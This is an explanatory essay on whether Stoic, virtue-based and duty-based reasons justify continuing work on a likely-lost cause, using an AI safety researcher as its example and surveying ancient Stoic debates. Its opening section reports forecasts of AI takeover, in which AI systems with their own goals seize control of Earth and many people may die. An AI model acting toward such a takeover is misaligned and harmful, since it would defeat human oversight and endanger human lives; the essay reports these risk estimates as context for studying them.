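# Stoic, virtue-based and duty-based reasons to act well when a cause is probably lost

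## The question and the main answers to it

People often keep working for causes they expect to lose, and moral philosophers have long argued about what reasons they have for doing so. One answer is based on results, since a small chance of a great good can be worth a lot of effort. The Stoic philosophers of ancient Greece and Rome told people to concern themselves with what is up to them, which includes their efforts but not whether they succeed. Other writers appeal to character, arguing that a good person would not stop, or to duty, arguing that she owes the effort whatever comes of it. In recent years these reasons have interested people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, because some of them expect to fail.

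Suppose a researcher in that field studies how to detect deception in AI systems. She thinks that systems far more capable than people will probably arrive within a decade or two, that nobody will know how to control them, and that most of what she cares about will then disappear. She expects her results to come too late or go unread. She has a family, some savings and other things she could do with her time. Why should she keep doing this work?

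Some people really are in her position. Ruby, a writer on the forum LessWrong, compares it in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* to having a loved one with a terminal illness and an uncertain but fairly small number of years left, except that everyone has the illness. Ruby had recently become a parent and did not know whether the child would reach adolescence.

### Who expects to fail

This fear is current and disputed. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported for Forbes Australia that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard technique for training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems with their own goals would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would have about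 as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes that definition, along with Christiano's view that many people would be reasonably likely to die during the takeover or soon after. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

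The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives much lower figures. Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A panel of four leading AI models, questioned in September, gave 6% and 12.3%. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's figure for 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

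Some of these numbers measure different events. The institute asked about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of the world's people, so a takeover that left nearly everyone alive would count toward Christiano's estimate but not toward those of the institute's forecasters. The difference in definition can hardly explain the whole gap, though. For the next twelve months, the AI models gave 0.01%, about a thousandth of Christiano's figure. People also disagree about whether such scenarios deserve much credence. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacks them at length in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

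A *likely-lost cause* here means an aim that the person pursuing it expects, but does not know, will fail. A high risk of catastrophe is not enough to make a cause likely lost. Someone who shares Alexander's estimate does not have such a cause, since she thinks that humanity will more likely than not survive. Ruby does have one, and guesses in the essay that the chance of things going well is 3%, or perhaps 5%. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism, come close. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) call human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. But they add that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it, so even their forecast depends on what people do.

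The researcher may therefore be wrong about the odds, and if she is, the easiest answer to her question is to correct her estimate. The question is harder if she has thought about the odds as well as she can and still expects to lose.

### What "hopeless" can mean

When she tells a friend that it is hopeless, she could mean that success is improbable, that her own effort makes no difference, or that failure is certain. These thoughts are easy to confuse in a low mood, but they have different implications.

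Suppose a hiker is missing in a snowstorm. If nobody goes out, he has a 1% chance of living through the night; if the one available volunteer searches for him, he has a 6% chance. She will probably fail to save him, but her search adds five percentage points to his chance of living, and hardly anyone would tell her to stay home because the odds are poor. On the next mountain, two hundred people are already looking for a second hiker, who has a 95% chance of surviving. One more searcher there would make no detectable difference. She would therefore help more by joining the search that will probably fail.

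Let *p*₁ be the chance of success if a person makes the effort and *p*₀ the chance if she does not. Her *marginal difference*, *p*₁ − *p*₀, is the amount by which her effort changes the probability of success. This difference cannot exceed *p*₁, so if the chance of success with her effort is 6%, she has added at most 6 percentage points. She may have added less, and the difference can even be negative, as when a rescuer sets off an avalanche. A low chance of success guarantees that her effort makes no difference to the result only if that chance is zero whatever she does.

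The size of the stakes also matters. If the researcher's whole career raised the chance of avoiding human extinction from 3% to 3.001%, the expected gain among eight billion people would be 80,000 lives, more than most doctors could hope to save. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, so the example can't show that her work is worth doing. But it does show that such work could be worth doing even if it will probably fail.

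Low odds and small differences may still go together in practice. Ruby pictures hope as an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, and thinks it reasonable to sacrifice less of one's present life when one is at the bottom, where effort has less traction. If the curve has that shape, a pessimist has some grounds for thinking that a month of work buys less than it would at even odds. That is a further claim about the world, which she would need to support separately. (Some writers prefer to count progress in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, on which scale gains at the bottom look as large as gains in the middle.)

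Ruby declines to claim certainty, because nobody has built a superintelligence before and some assumption may be mistaken. The essay also describes two pressures towards claiming it anyway. Uncertainty is hard to bear, so a person may be tempted to raise her estimate of doom just to feel that she knows where she stands, and depression makes every forecast more pessimistic. Both observations come from introspection, but they give the researcher a reason to check her judgment again before she moves from "unlikely" to "impossible". That step matters because once she thinks no chance remains, she can no longer work in order to prevent the catastrophe and needs some other reason to work.

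### Results, character and duty

*Consequentialism* holds that an act is right because of how good its results are, or are expected to be. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which counts the happiness and suffering of everyone affected. Since nobody knows the future, a consequentialist usually weighs each possible result by its probability. The researcher would then ask whether a day at work does more expected good than the other things she could do with it. That depends on how much difference her work makes and on her alternatives, so poor odds alone do not settle it. Ruby argues similarly that a person who has lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would not burn the last thousand. The consequentialist answer has two weaknesses. It relies on estimates of very small probabilities that nobody can check, and it no longer supports her work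 if that work really makes no difference. A consistent consequentialist would then tell her to find other work or spend the time with her children.

*Virtue ethics* is the family of views that explain good action through good character. For Aristotle, virtues such as courage and justice are settled dispositions to feel and act well, and they need practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. On one common modern formula, an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Ruby asks almost the same question, how a good person lives in such times, and answers that such a person does not quit and retire to the countryside, because failure is not certain. This appeal to character therefore still depends on the odds. It is hard to see how it could avoid doing so if wisdom is one of the virtues, since a captain who sacrifices her crew for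 an impossible target is reckless. The Stoics belong to this family but hold the more radical doctrine that virtue is the only good. Epictetus divides what is up to us from what is not (modern readers call this the dichotomy of control), and the outcome of her research is clearly not up to her.

A *duty-based* or *deontological* reason comes from what a person owes, and does not depend on the total good that the act produces. Immanuel Kant is the central figure in this tradition, but a reader can recognise these reasons without accepting his system. Someone who has promised to sit with a dying friend should go, even if she could cheer up more people at a party and her visit will not save him. The researcher may owe her effort to colleagues who planned around it or to donors who paid for it. She may also owe it as repair if she helped to build the systems that she now fears. These obligations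 do not arise from the odds of success, so poor odds do not cancel them. But nobody can owe what she is unable to do, so the researcher can owe an honest attempt at prevention but not prevention itself, and a promise to colleagues may bind her only until she has given proper notice.

The three families differ more often over why someone should act than over what she should do. A consequentialist can praise courage for its results, and Kant counted helping others among our duties. On an ordinary day, all three might give the researcher a reason to work. To see where they could recommend different acts, one has to look at the role the reason plays.

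### What justifies an act and what moves a person

Suppose a nurse takes an extra night shift because she likes an elderly patient. Her affection moves her to take the shift, but the shift is justified because the ward is short of staff and patients would suffer without her. This difference between motive and justification doesn't mean there is anything wrong with her or the shift. The same can hold for the researcher. She may be moved to work by pride, or by the thought of how her colleagues would react if she stayed at home. Those feelings might be too slight to justify a career, but the career might still have an excellent justification.

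Philosophers draw a related distinction between a *criterion*, which states what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, which is how a person decides what to do. A driver who thinks that traffic rules are right only because they prevent deaths still stops at each red light without estimating the deaths. If she calculated every time, she would be slower and would sometimes fool herself in her own favour, so by her own criterion she should decide by a rule. A decision procedure also differs from a motive. The driver's rule is to stop at red lights, but her motive for stopping may be fear of a fine.

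Ruby's essay applies this distinction to AI risk in a single sentence. In Ruby's view, consequentialist calculation determines what counts as virtuous, but "my human brain works more natively with notions of virtue". The criterion is still consequentialist, and asking what a good person would do is the decision procedure. Ruby also believes that human brains condense considerations about results into virtues better than into explicit principles. The essay supports this psychological claim with personal experience alone, and the claim could be true of only some people.

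A consequentialist who makes this arrangement risks keeping a rule or self-image after it has stopped leading to good results, and may not notice the change. Suppose the researcher has learned to think of herself as someone who does not give up on her project. A colleague then shows her that a duller project, in which she would get no credit, has twice the chance of helping. If she still wants above all to prevent the catastrophe, she changes projects, perhaps with regret. If she finds reasons to stay, she has come to care more about being someone who perseveres than about preventing the catastrophe.

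Every Stoic, virtue-based or duty-based reason she might be offered raises two questions. The first is whether the reason still holds when failure is likely, or depends on the effort having a fair chance of success. The second is whether adopting it would serve her aim of preventing the catastrophe, or replace that aim with another, such as having lived well or done her duty.

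## The Stoic account of what is up to us and why one should still aim

Poor odds do not weaken the Stoic reason for working on a likely-lost cause. If the researcher cares only about what is up to her, no rival laboratory or shortage of time can take away what she cares about. It is less clear that she could adopt this attitude and still be trying to prevent a catastrophe. Ancient critics asked the Stoics why anyone should aim at a result that is no concern of theirs. The Stoics' answers rest on a theory of value that people who quote Epictetus today often leave out.

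Zeno of Citium founded the school in Athens around 300 BCE, and Chrysippus, its third head, built its doctrines into a system. No complete work by either man survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* explains that historians piece early Stoic ethics together from later summaries, from Cicero, who sympathised with the Stoics but belonged to another school, and from opponents such as Plutarch. The complete books that survive are mostly by Romans of the imperial period: Seneca, Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius. Arguments about what the early Stoics meant therefore often depend on whether an opponent reported them fairly.

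### What is up to us

Epictetus, a former slave, taught philosophy in Rome until the emperor Domitian expelled the city's philosophers in 93 CE. His student Arrian wrote down his teaching in the *Discourses* and condensed it in the *Handbook*, which opens by dividing what is up to us from what is not. Judgment, impulse, desire, aversion and whatever else is our own doing are up to us, while the body, property, reputation and public office are not.

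In the first chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus explains why the line falls there. Reason is the only ability that can examine itself as well as everything else. A man can learn from grammar how to write to a friend, but not whether to write. Epictetus says the gods have put only this ability, the right use of impressions, in our power. He adds that a tyrant can chain a man's leg, but not even Zeus can overpower his choice.

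An *impression* is the way something strikes a person, such as the thought that an illness has ruined her life. On the Stoic account, she may be unable to stop the thought from occurring to her, but she can refuse it or accept it, and accepting it is called *assent*. An impulse, the mental event that sets off an action, is also an assent, to the thought that some action is the appropriate one. Emotions involve assent too. Distress at a diagnosis of heart disease, for example, includes the judgment that illness is bad for one's life. So when Epictetus lists judgment, impulse and desire, he is naming several uses of the power to assent. The Stoics thought that past events determine everything in the present, including assents, but that a thing is still up to someone if it comes about through her own assent.

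"Effort" in the everyday sense includes much more than this. A researcher's resolution to spend Tuesday on an experiment is up to her, but whether she spends Tuesday that way depends on her health, the trains and the servers. Even her concentration may fail after a bad night. Someone who says today that all she can do is try usually has in mind long hours at a desk, and Epictetus would say that most of that is not up to her. Chrysippus went further than most people would. Klein (2014), in *Of Archery and Virtue*, quotes Seneca's report that Chrysippus's teacher Cleanthes said walking was breath stretching from the mind to the feet, while Chrysippus said it was the mind itself. If Chrysippus was right, a sudden paralysis could stop a person's legs without stopping her act.

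Epictetus thought people should still try when the outcome is not up to them. In *Discourses* 2.5 he describes a passenger on a sea voyage, who can choose the captain, the sailors and the day of sailing, and should choose them with care. When a storm comes, the passenger has done his part and the rest is the captain's business. If the ship goes down, he can still drown without screaming or blaming God.

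William Irvine, an American philosopher whose *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009) introduced many readers to Stoicism, thinks that two classes are too few and adds a third for things we control partly. A tennis player, for example, does not fully control whether he wins, but practice improves his chances. Irvine advises people to set themselves internal goals about such things, so the player should aim to play as well as he can rather than to win. Irvine also doubts that desires belong among the things we control completely, because they often arise without our choosing them, and he puts our goals and values there instead.

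Irvine's third class reduces to the two Epictetus already has. Winning depends partly on the player's decisions, which Epictetus counts as up to the player, and partly on his opponent, the wind and his own knees, which Epictetus counts as not up to him. The internal goal is also less safe than it looks, since a player who pulls a muscle in the first set will not play as well as he can. Still, Irvine has noticed that Epictetus's division leaves out influence. A researcher choosing between two projects needs to know how much each would change the odds, but under Epictetus's division the success of both is simply not up to her. Influence over a result is worth knowing about only if the result matters, and the Stoics had an unusual view of whether results matter.

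### Why only virtue is good

Greek moral philosophers generally assumed that a person has one final goal, or *end* (*telos*), for the sake of which she does everything else. They called it *eudaimonia*, which is usually translated as "happiness" but refers to a life that goes well more than to a person's mood. The schools disagreed about what such a life contains. Aristotle, at least as later Greeks read him, thought that a good life requires virtue and a fair supply of health, money and other things that bad luck can take away.

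The Stoics thought that virtue was enough for happiness. One of their arguments was that just as what is hot heats things and does not chill them, what is good benefits people and does not harm them. Wealth and health no more benefit people than harm them, so they are not good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the Stoics meant that money never makes anybody's life better or worse, which is a stronger claim than the familiar one that it helps some people and ruins others. They accepted the consequences, including that a virtuous man on the rack is exactly as happy as he was before the torture began.

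The Stoics held that virtue is a kind of knowledge, and that having knowledge depends only on how one gives or withholds assent. If assent is up to us, as Epictetus's division holds, then virtue is too. And if virtue is all that a good life needs, no one can lose a good life through bad luck.

Klein, in *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents*, uses a report by Plutarch to identify a further motive for Chrysippus's view. Chrysippus thought that justice was not secure if pleasure or health formed part of the end. If health helps to make a life go well, we can imagine a case in which a small injustice would bring a great deal of health, and even a just person would then have some reason to commit it. Chrysippus removed that reason by denying that health was a good at all. This is hard to accept, because it means that staying alive is not a good either.

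Everything apart from virtue and vice is therefore *indifferent*, in the sense that having it makes no difference to whether a life goes well. Aristo of Chios, a student of Zeno's, refused to rank indifferent things. Chrysippus answered that virtue would then have nothing to work on, since people show wisdom in how they pick among such things. The standard Stoic view became that some indifferents, such as life, health and wealth, accord with nature and are *preferred*. Their opposites are *dispreferred*, and a few matters, such as how many hairs are on one's head, are neither. The Stoics distinguished the two attitudes involved by saying that a person "selects" what is preferred but "chooses" only what is good.

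The Stoics took selecting among indifferents seriously, and held that someone who neglects her health in ordinary circumstances is failing to be rational, even though being healthy will not make her life better. Selecting is not selfish either, since they thought that justice consists in giving each person the right share of indifferents and covers every human being, however distant.

A Stoic researcher would therefore have ample reason to work against a catastrophe. Human survival is a preferred indifferent on the largest scale, and justice would require her to pursue it on behalf of billions of people. But if she did everything right and humanity died out anyway, the extinction would not be bad in the strict Stoic sense. She also couldn't object that the dead lose the chance to be virtuous, because the Stoics held that a long virtuous life is no happier than a short one.

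Several leading Stoics tried to define the end in a way that made room for both virtue and selection. The University of Vermont's *The Final End*, course notes built around the ancient texts, collects their attempts. Zeno said the end was "living in agreement". According to one ancient summary, Cleanthes added "with nature", though another credits Zeno with the longer version. Chrysippus spoke of living by one's experience of what happens by nature. In the second century BCE, Diogenes of Babylon defined the end as reasoning well in selecting things that accord with nature and rejecting those that do not. His successor, Antipater of Tarsus, also defined it as doing everything in one's power, constantly and without deviation, to obtain the things that nature prefers.

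Antipater held that the goal of life lies in striving, whereas Diogenes had placed it in reasoning. Antipater's version therefore comes closest to the modern advice to do one's best, which the AI safety writer Duncan Sabien has adapted. It is also the easiest to attack, because Antipater could not describe the striving without saying what it aimed at, and on his own theory, attaining that aim makes no difference to whether a life is good.

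### The archer and the critics

In Cicero's *De Finibus*, a Stoic spokesman addresses the suspicion that the school has two ends, virtue and the getting of preferred things. He asks his listeners to imagine a man aiming a spear or an arrow at a mark. The man must do all he can to aim straight, and doing all he can corresponds to the highest good. Hitting the mark is something to select but not to desire as a good.

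Greek philosophers called a skill like this one *stochastic*, from a word for aiming. Performing such a skill perfectly does not guarantee the result. A carpenter who makes a wobbly table from sound timber has worked badly, but a doctor may treat a patient perfectly and lose him, or blunder and see him recover. Aristotle dealt with such cases by distinguishing the function of medicine, which is to promote health as far as possible, from its end, which is health. He added that doctors can properly treat even a patient who cannot recover.

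Aristotle's doctor has done her job even if the patient dies. She still wants him to live, and Aristotle thought this desire rational because health is what makes medicine worth practising. The Stoics could not say this, and Klein concludes that, by their standards, a doctor who desires to cure her patient has a mistaken motive. She will do everything in her power to cure him, since her art requires it, but if she is fully rational she will not desire the cure, because desiring it means wrongly believing that it is good.

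Plutarch found this ridiculous. He thought that anyone who said an archer does everything in his power for the sake of doing everything in his power, and not to hit the target, would seem to be talking in riddles. He compared it to saying that health exists for the sake of medicines.

Many of these criticisms probably go back to Carneades, a second-century BCE sceptic from Plato's Academy who was known for arguing both sides of any question. He argued against the Stoics that every skill aims at something outside itself, as medicine aims at health and navigation at steering a ship. So if wisdom is the skill of living, as the Stoics said, it must also have an aim outside itself.

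The Stoics have trouble explaining what that outside thing is worth. If getting it helps to make a life go well, virtue is not the only good and the Stoics agree with Aristotle. If it is worth getting for its own sake but adds nothing to a good life, people have two final goals, and the Stoics have given up the assumption that people do everything for the sake of one. If it isn't worth getting at all, the archer has no reason to shoot. The University of Vermont notes compare the Stoics to an obsessive collector of rubber bands. Her hobby isn't admirable, and it looks even worse if she adds that she doesn't care whether she gets any.

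### Can doing one's best be the goal?

Antipater seems to have answered Carneades at length, and his reply may have used the stochastic skills, such as archery. *Stoic Values* (White 1990) sets out a reconstruction by the historian Gisela Striker. In this reconstruction, a sudden gust of wind can make even a well-aimed arrow miss, so it would be unreasonable to judge an archer by each shot. The goal of archery must then be to shoot well, which an archer can do without hitting anything.

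White is rightly unpersuaded. People who practise these skills care a lot about results. Doctors want their patients to recover, archers wait for the wind to drop, and a golfer whose ball has blown into a pond still cares where it landed, even if his swing was good. Chance makes results a poor measure of skill, but they still matter. Aristotle also thought that people deserve praise and blame only for what they can control, so someone who takes only this idea from the archer has learned some useful common sense that she could accept without becoming a Stoic.

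Terence Irwin, another historian of ancient ethics, defends the Stoics by distinguishing an end from an *objective*. On his reading, virtue is the end, and a life supplied with natural advantages is an objective that people also care about for its own sake. The archer's happiness depends only on shooting well, but she also cares independently about hitting the target. This reading would suit the researcher, who could still care about the catastrophe itself without making her happiness depend on whether it happens.

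White objects that this account leaves the two concerns unconnected, so it is unclear why a tendency to pursue certain objectives should count as virtue. In his paper on indifferents, Klein adds that the reading brings back the conflict Chrysippus wanted to rule out. On a sinking ship, a passenger ought to give the only life preserver to someone else. If his own survival matters independently of virtue, he has some reason to keep it, and he loses something of value by doing right. An interpreter can avoid this result only by saying that the passenger's survival stops having value just when virtue requires him to give it up, which Klein finds too convenient to believe.

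These are serious objections to Irwin's reading as history. They matter less to a modern reader, who doesn't have to defend Chrysippus. Most people already believe that the passenger who gives up the life preserver loses something of value and should give it up anyway. The two-concern view also doesn't depend on belief in gods. But it can't make the researcher's failure a matter of indifference, because on this view she would have failed at something she rightly cared about for its own sake.

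### Acting with reservation

The Stoics also thought that a wise person acts with *reservation* when she aims at something she might not get. Seneca writes that she will sail unless something happens, and that a candidate will become a magistrate unless something prevents it. In the *Handbook*, Epictetus tells beginners to give up desire altogether for now and to act on impulses lightly and with reservation. Scholars disagree about what the "unless" condition attaches to.

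Brad Inwood's *Ethics and Human Action in Early Stoicism* (1985) connects reservation with the wise person's aims. To use White's example, she wants to visit her parents only with reservation, but she aims without reservation to do her best to visit them. No snowstorm can frustrate that second aim, so she is never disappointed. Tad Brennan puts the uncertainty in her beliefs. A wise person never accepts a falsehood, so she will not accept that she *will* arrive, only that she will *probably* arrive. That judgment remains true on the evidence she had, even if the road turns out to be closed. Klein follows Brennan and describes reservation as a qualification she puts on her judgments about the future because she knows only part of what Zeus intends.

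The difference matters when a cause is probably lost. If reservation belongs in the researcher's beliefs, she only has to forecast honestly, which in her case means accepting that she will probably fail. She can still keep working to prevent the catastrophe. If reservation belongs in her aims, she has a new aim, which she can achieve even if the catastrophe happens.

The new aim would not solve the Stoics' problem either. White points out that if it is puzzling for virtue to involve aiming at indifferent things, it is just as puzzling for virtue to involve doing one's best to get them. Nobody admires the collector more for doing her best to acquire rubber bands. White allows that Inwood may be right about how a wise person copes with chance, but he argues that this is a separate problem, and that solving it does not explain why she chose this target in the first place. If a friend tells the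 researcher that doing her best is all that counts, she could likewise ask what she should do her best at, and why.

### Games and dancing

In his 2014 paper, Klein argues that the Stoics never meant to compare virtue to archery. He thinks the comparison came from Carneades, who wanted to push them towards Aristotle, and that Cicero's archer is part of their reply. Oddly, this archer sets out only to aim well. Klein thinks the oddity is deliberate and shows that a Stoic is unlike ordinary archers, who want to hit the target. The Latin of the passage is confusing and may be corrupt, so it cannot settle the matter alone. But a little later in the same book, Cicero's spokesman says outright that wisdom is like acting or dancing, where the end lies in the performance itself, and not like navigation or medicine.

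The Stoics can answer Carneades with the example of dancing. He assumed that every skill gets its value from a separate product, and dancing has none. But it is hard to see what a dancer is aiming at, in the way that someone looking after her health or her children is. Games are a better example, because a player has to try to get the ball somewhere.

Klein draws on Bernard Suits and Thomas Hurka. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka used that definition to argue against Aristotle, who said that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity. Golf seems to be a counterexample. Nobody thinks the world is better because a ball is in a hole, but getting it there in one stroke from 220 yards may be a fine achievement. The activity needs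 the goal, but its value comes from how the player pursues that goal. Hurka regarded this as a modern idea about value, but Klein replies that the Stoics had it first.

His best evidence is *Discourses* 2.5, where Epictetus asks how a person can be both careful and calm about outcomes. Epictetus admits that this is difficult, but says that happiness would be impossible if nobody could do it. He gives the example of people playing games. Dice players do not care about the counters and cannot know what they will throw, but they take great care over how they use the result. Ball players do not care whether the ball itself is good or bad. Their skill lies in throwing and catching, and if they become frightened or start shouting instructions at one another, the game turns into a quarrel.

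Epictetus then says that Socrates knew how to play ball. At his trial, on a charge of not believing in the gods, Socrates got his accuser to agree that he believed in demigods, who are the children of gods. He joked, with his life at stake, that nobody could believe in mules but not in asses. Epictetus says the "ball" was prison, exile, a cup of poison, the loss of his wife and the orphaning of his children, and that Socrates still handled it well.

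Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient ethics, denies that ancient writers took sport as a model of virtue, because sport was violent and competitive and virtue was supposed to restrain such impulses. Klein counts at least six places where Epictetus compares virtue to skill in a game, and cites reports that Chrysippus, who was said to have been a distance runner, used both a game of catch and a footrace as comparisons. Klein seems to have the better case on the history, but that doesn't settle whether the comparison justifies the Stoic position.

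Brennan thinks the comparison with games shows very little. According to the University of Vermont notes on his view, people usually play games for reasons outside the game, such as exercise, company or practice at something useful. The comparison therefore proves only that it is sometimes rational to pursue something that has no value in itself, which is enough to refute Plutarch but doesn't explain why anyone should play the Stoics' game in particular. The notes list three explanations the Stoics could give: Zeus himself plays it and we have reason to imitate him, nature made us to play it, and virtue needs material to work on, as a sculptor needs stone.

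Only the last of these still holds if there is no providence, and it is too weak to help the researcher. She could show patience and courage in preventing extinction, but she could show the same qualities in climbing mountains or nursing a sick aunt. If all she needs is material for virtue, she has no reason to prefer one of these activities to another.

Her work also lacks the two features that Suits and Hurka relied on. A golfer accepts obstacles that he could avoid, and if he carries the ball to the hole in his hand, he hasn't played golf. The researcher did not choose her obstacles and would gladly be rid of them. If a stranger solved her problem with a trick that took no skill, she would have what she had been working for, whereas a tennis player whose opponent goes home after one set has lost the afternoon of tennis he wanted. Her goal is also not trivial. Hurka's explanation of why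 golf is worth playing starts from the fact that it does not matter where the ball is. Hardly anyone can think about a child's death in that way, and it is natural to resist comparing Socrates' children to a ball.

Still, part of Hurka's idea carries over. He claimed that playing a game well is good in itself, which does not require that nothing else be good. A modern reader can agree that perseverance and grace under pressure are valuable in themselves, even when they fail, and also hold that it matters enormously whether people live. On that view, a failed attempt to save them has some value, but the failure is not indifferent.

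### Nature's plan

Another defence of the Stoics treats preferred things as evidence. John Cooper and Brennan sketched it earlier, and Klein gives the full version in his paper on indifferents, where he argues for it partly by ruling out three alternatives. The first is that health is a very small good beside virtue, like a lamp in sunlight or a drop of honey in the Aegean. Cicero uses those images, but elsewhere he says that the two values differ in kind, and the Stoics denied that happiness could increase at all. The second is that health helps people to become virtuous, which the Stoics also denied. The third, that health is worth having for its own sake, leads back to Irwin's two concerns and the problem of the life preserver.

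Klein illustrates his own proposal with a thermometer. A mother takes her child's temperature, sees that it is dangerously high and drives to the hospital. She might well give the reading as her reason, but her aim isn't to lower the reading. It matters to her as evidence about her child's health. Klein finds a similar structure in the English theologian William Paley (d. 1805). Paley believed that an act is right because God commands it, and that people find out what God commands by asking what would increase the general happiness. On this view, an act's effect on happiness is only evidence that the act is right.

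The Stoics believed that Zeus, whom they identified with the reason that runs through the whole universe, arranges everything for the best, and that to live well is to bring one's own mind into line with his. Human beings can't see the whole plan. They can see, however, that nature generally equips living things to stay alive and healthy and to look after their young. So when a person doesn't know what will happen, the fact that an action would protect someone's health is good evidence that it fits the plan. (Chrysippus added that if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would seek illness.)

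This account answers both parts of the critics' dilemma. The archer has a reason to aim because aiming at preferred things is her best way of following nature. If she misses, she has lost nothing that mattered, since the miss shows only that nature's plan was different from what she had reasonably supposed. The account also removes the conflict over the life preserver. A person who chooses the greater of two conflicting goods still loses the lesser, but nothing is lost when evidence turns out to be misleading. If the thermometer is broken and the child is well, the high reading no longer gives her mother even a small reason to drive to the hospital.

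Klein calls his account a reconstruction and grants that no surviving text states it in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a promising attempt to rescue the Stoics and says scholars still debate whether they can be rescued. White had earlier proposed something similar. In his view, a fully wise person understands the whole pattern of right action and does an act because it fits that pattern. Everyone else follows rough rules, such as honouring one's parents, as the nearest they can get to that understanding. He reads Cicero's archer the same way, and points out that Cicero never mentions wind. On this reading, the target stands for doing the right thing, and people aim at what the ordinary rules tell them to do because they have only an approximate idea of what the right thing is.

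This reply defends the ancient Stoics better than any of the others, but it is also the one that a reader without their religion is least able to use. If nature has no plan, the thermometer is not measuring anything. Evolution may well explain why people want to live and protect their children, but a desire is not wise to follow just because it evolved. And if humanity died out, nobody could console the researcher by saying that it had been for the best.

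She might keep the structure but change what the evidence is about, and say that saving lives is usually a sign that morality requires an act. She would then have to explain why morality usually requires people to save lives. The obvious answer is that it is good for people to live, but then their survival is itself a reason to act and not only a sign of what morality requires. She could answer instead that she owes people protection whether or not survival is good for them. That may be true, but it is a duty-based reason and would need its own defence.

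Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic emperor, asked himself how to live if there were no providence. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*, he tells himself that if the world is mere confusion with nobody in charge, he should be content that he has a ruling intelligence of his own. This could steady someone in a frightening time, but the passage gives no basis for deciding what to do. The same encyclopedia suggests that preferred things have value because they affect a person's ability to practise virtue. That explanation needs no gods, and it is plausible that hungry and frightened people find it harder to be just. But the ancient Stoics rejected it because it makes health and safety useful for living well, so that living well depends partly on luck. It would also be a strange reason for trying to prevent human extinction, since parents who fear for their child's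 life are not mainly worried that the child will miss the chance to develop a good character.

Epictetus's passenger is easier to learn from than his ball player. She chooses her captain and sailing day carefully because she wants to arrive. Once a storm comes, she has no reason to torment herself about the weather, and she can ask whether there is anything left for her to do. The researcher can take the same approach without believing that the outcome is indifferent or that Zeus decided it. She should not expect this approach to protect her as completely as Epictetus promised his students. If her cause fails and her family dies, she will have lost what she set out to save, however well she acted.

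## When Stoics thought a good person should fight on and when to withdraw

The Stoics disagreed about what a good person does when a cause starts to fail. They usually advised people to take part in public life, but in Seneca's *On Peace of Mind*, his friend Serenus remarks that Zeno, Cleanthes and Chrysippus all gave this advice and none of them followed it. Seneca praised a man who stood by a doomed republic, but he also defended people who give up on a corrupt one.

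### Refusing to give way

The emperor Vespasian once sent word to a senator, Helvidius Priscus, to stay away from the Senate. Epictetus says in *The Works of Epictetus* that Priscus answered that the emperor could expel him, but that as long as he was a senator he had to go. Vespasian told him at least to keep quiet. Priscus agreed, provided that nobody asked for his opinion. Vespasian said that he had to ask, and Priscus replied that he would then have to say what he thought right. When Vespasian threatened to kill him, Priscus asked when he had ever claimed to be immortal. Vespasian eventually had him killed, though according to a translator's note based on the historian Suetonius, he gave the order reluctantly and tried too late to cancel it.

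Epictetus imagines someone asking what good Priscus did, since he was only one man. He replies that Priscus did the good that the purple border does for a Roman noble's garment, being beautiful in itself and setting a good example to the rest. Only the beauty is independent of results, because an example does good only if somebody follows it. Epictetus also remarks that Vespasian would not have bothered to ban a more timid senator, who would have sat there like a statue or said whatever the emperor wanted to hear. If so, the ban was some evidence that one honest speaker made a difference.

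Priscus's duty to attend came from his office. Epictetus thought people have such duties because each is part of a city, and of the larger city of gods and human beings, much as a foot is part of a body. These duties have limits, so Priscus could have stayed at home with a clear conscience if Vespasian had expelled him. Similarly, the researcher's post might oblige her to report a finding that her managers will probably ignore, but it does not oblige her to keep the post for life.

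Epictetus did not think everyone should behave like Priscus, either. He tells of Florus, who asked Agrippinus whether he should perform in Nero's shows, as the emperor wished. Agrippinus told him to go. When Florus asked why he wasn't going himself, Agrippinus replied that he did not even consider it. Epictetus says that people sell themselves at different prices and that each has to know his own.

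This makes character a poor guide for anyone unsure what their character requires. In the same chapter, an athlete dies because he refuses a humiliating amputation, and Epictetus approves, since the man had been an Olympic champion. Many readers will think the athlete threw his life away. He and Priscus both acted in character, so if only one was right, the reason must be something other than character, perhaps that Priscus had something to say on other people's behalf.

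A humbler story in *Discourses* 2.7 is closer to the researcher's situation. A woman wanted to send a month's provisions to Gratilla, who was in exile. Someone warned her that the emperor Domitian would seize them, and she answered that she would rather he seized everything than that she sent nothing. Epictetus tells the story to shame people who consult diviners before doing their duty. He argues that a man who ought to risk his life for a friend doesn't need a diviner to tell him about the danger. His argument works well for forecasts of what will happen to the person who acts, but a forecast that the food will never arrive gives the woman a reason to look for a different way of feeding Gratilla.

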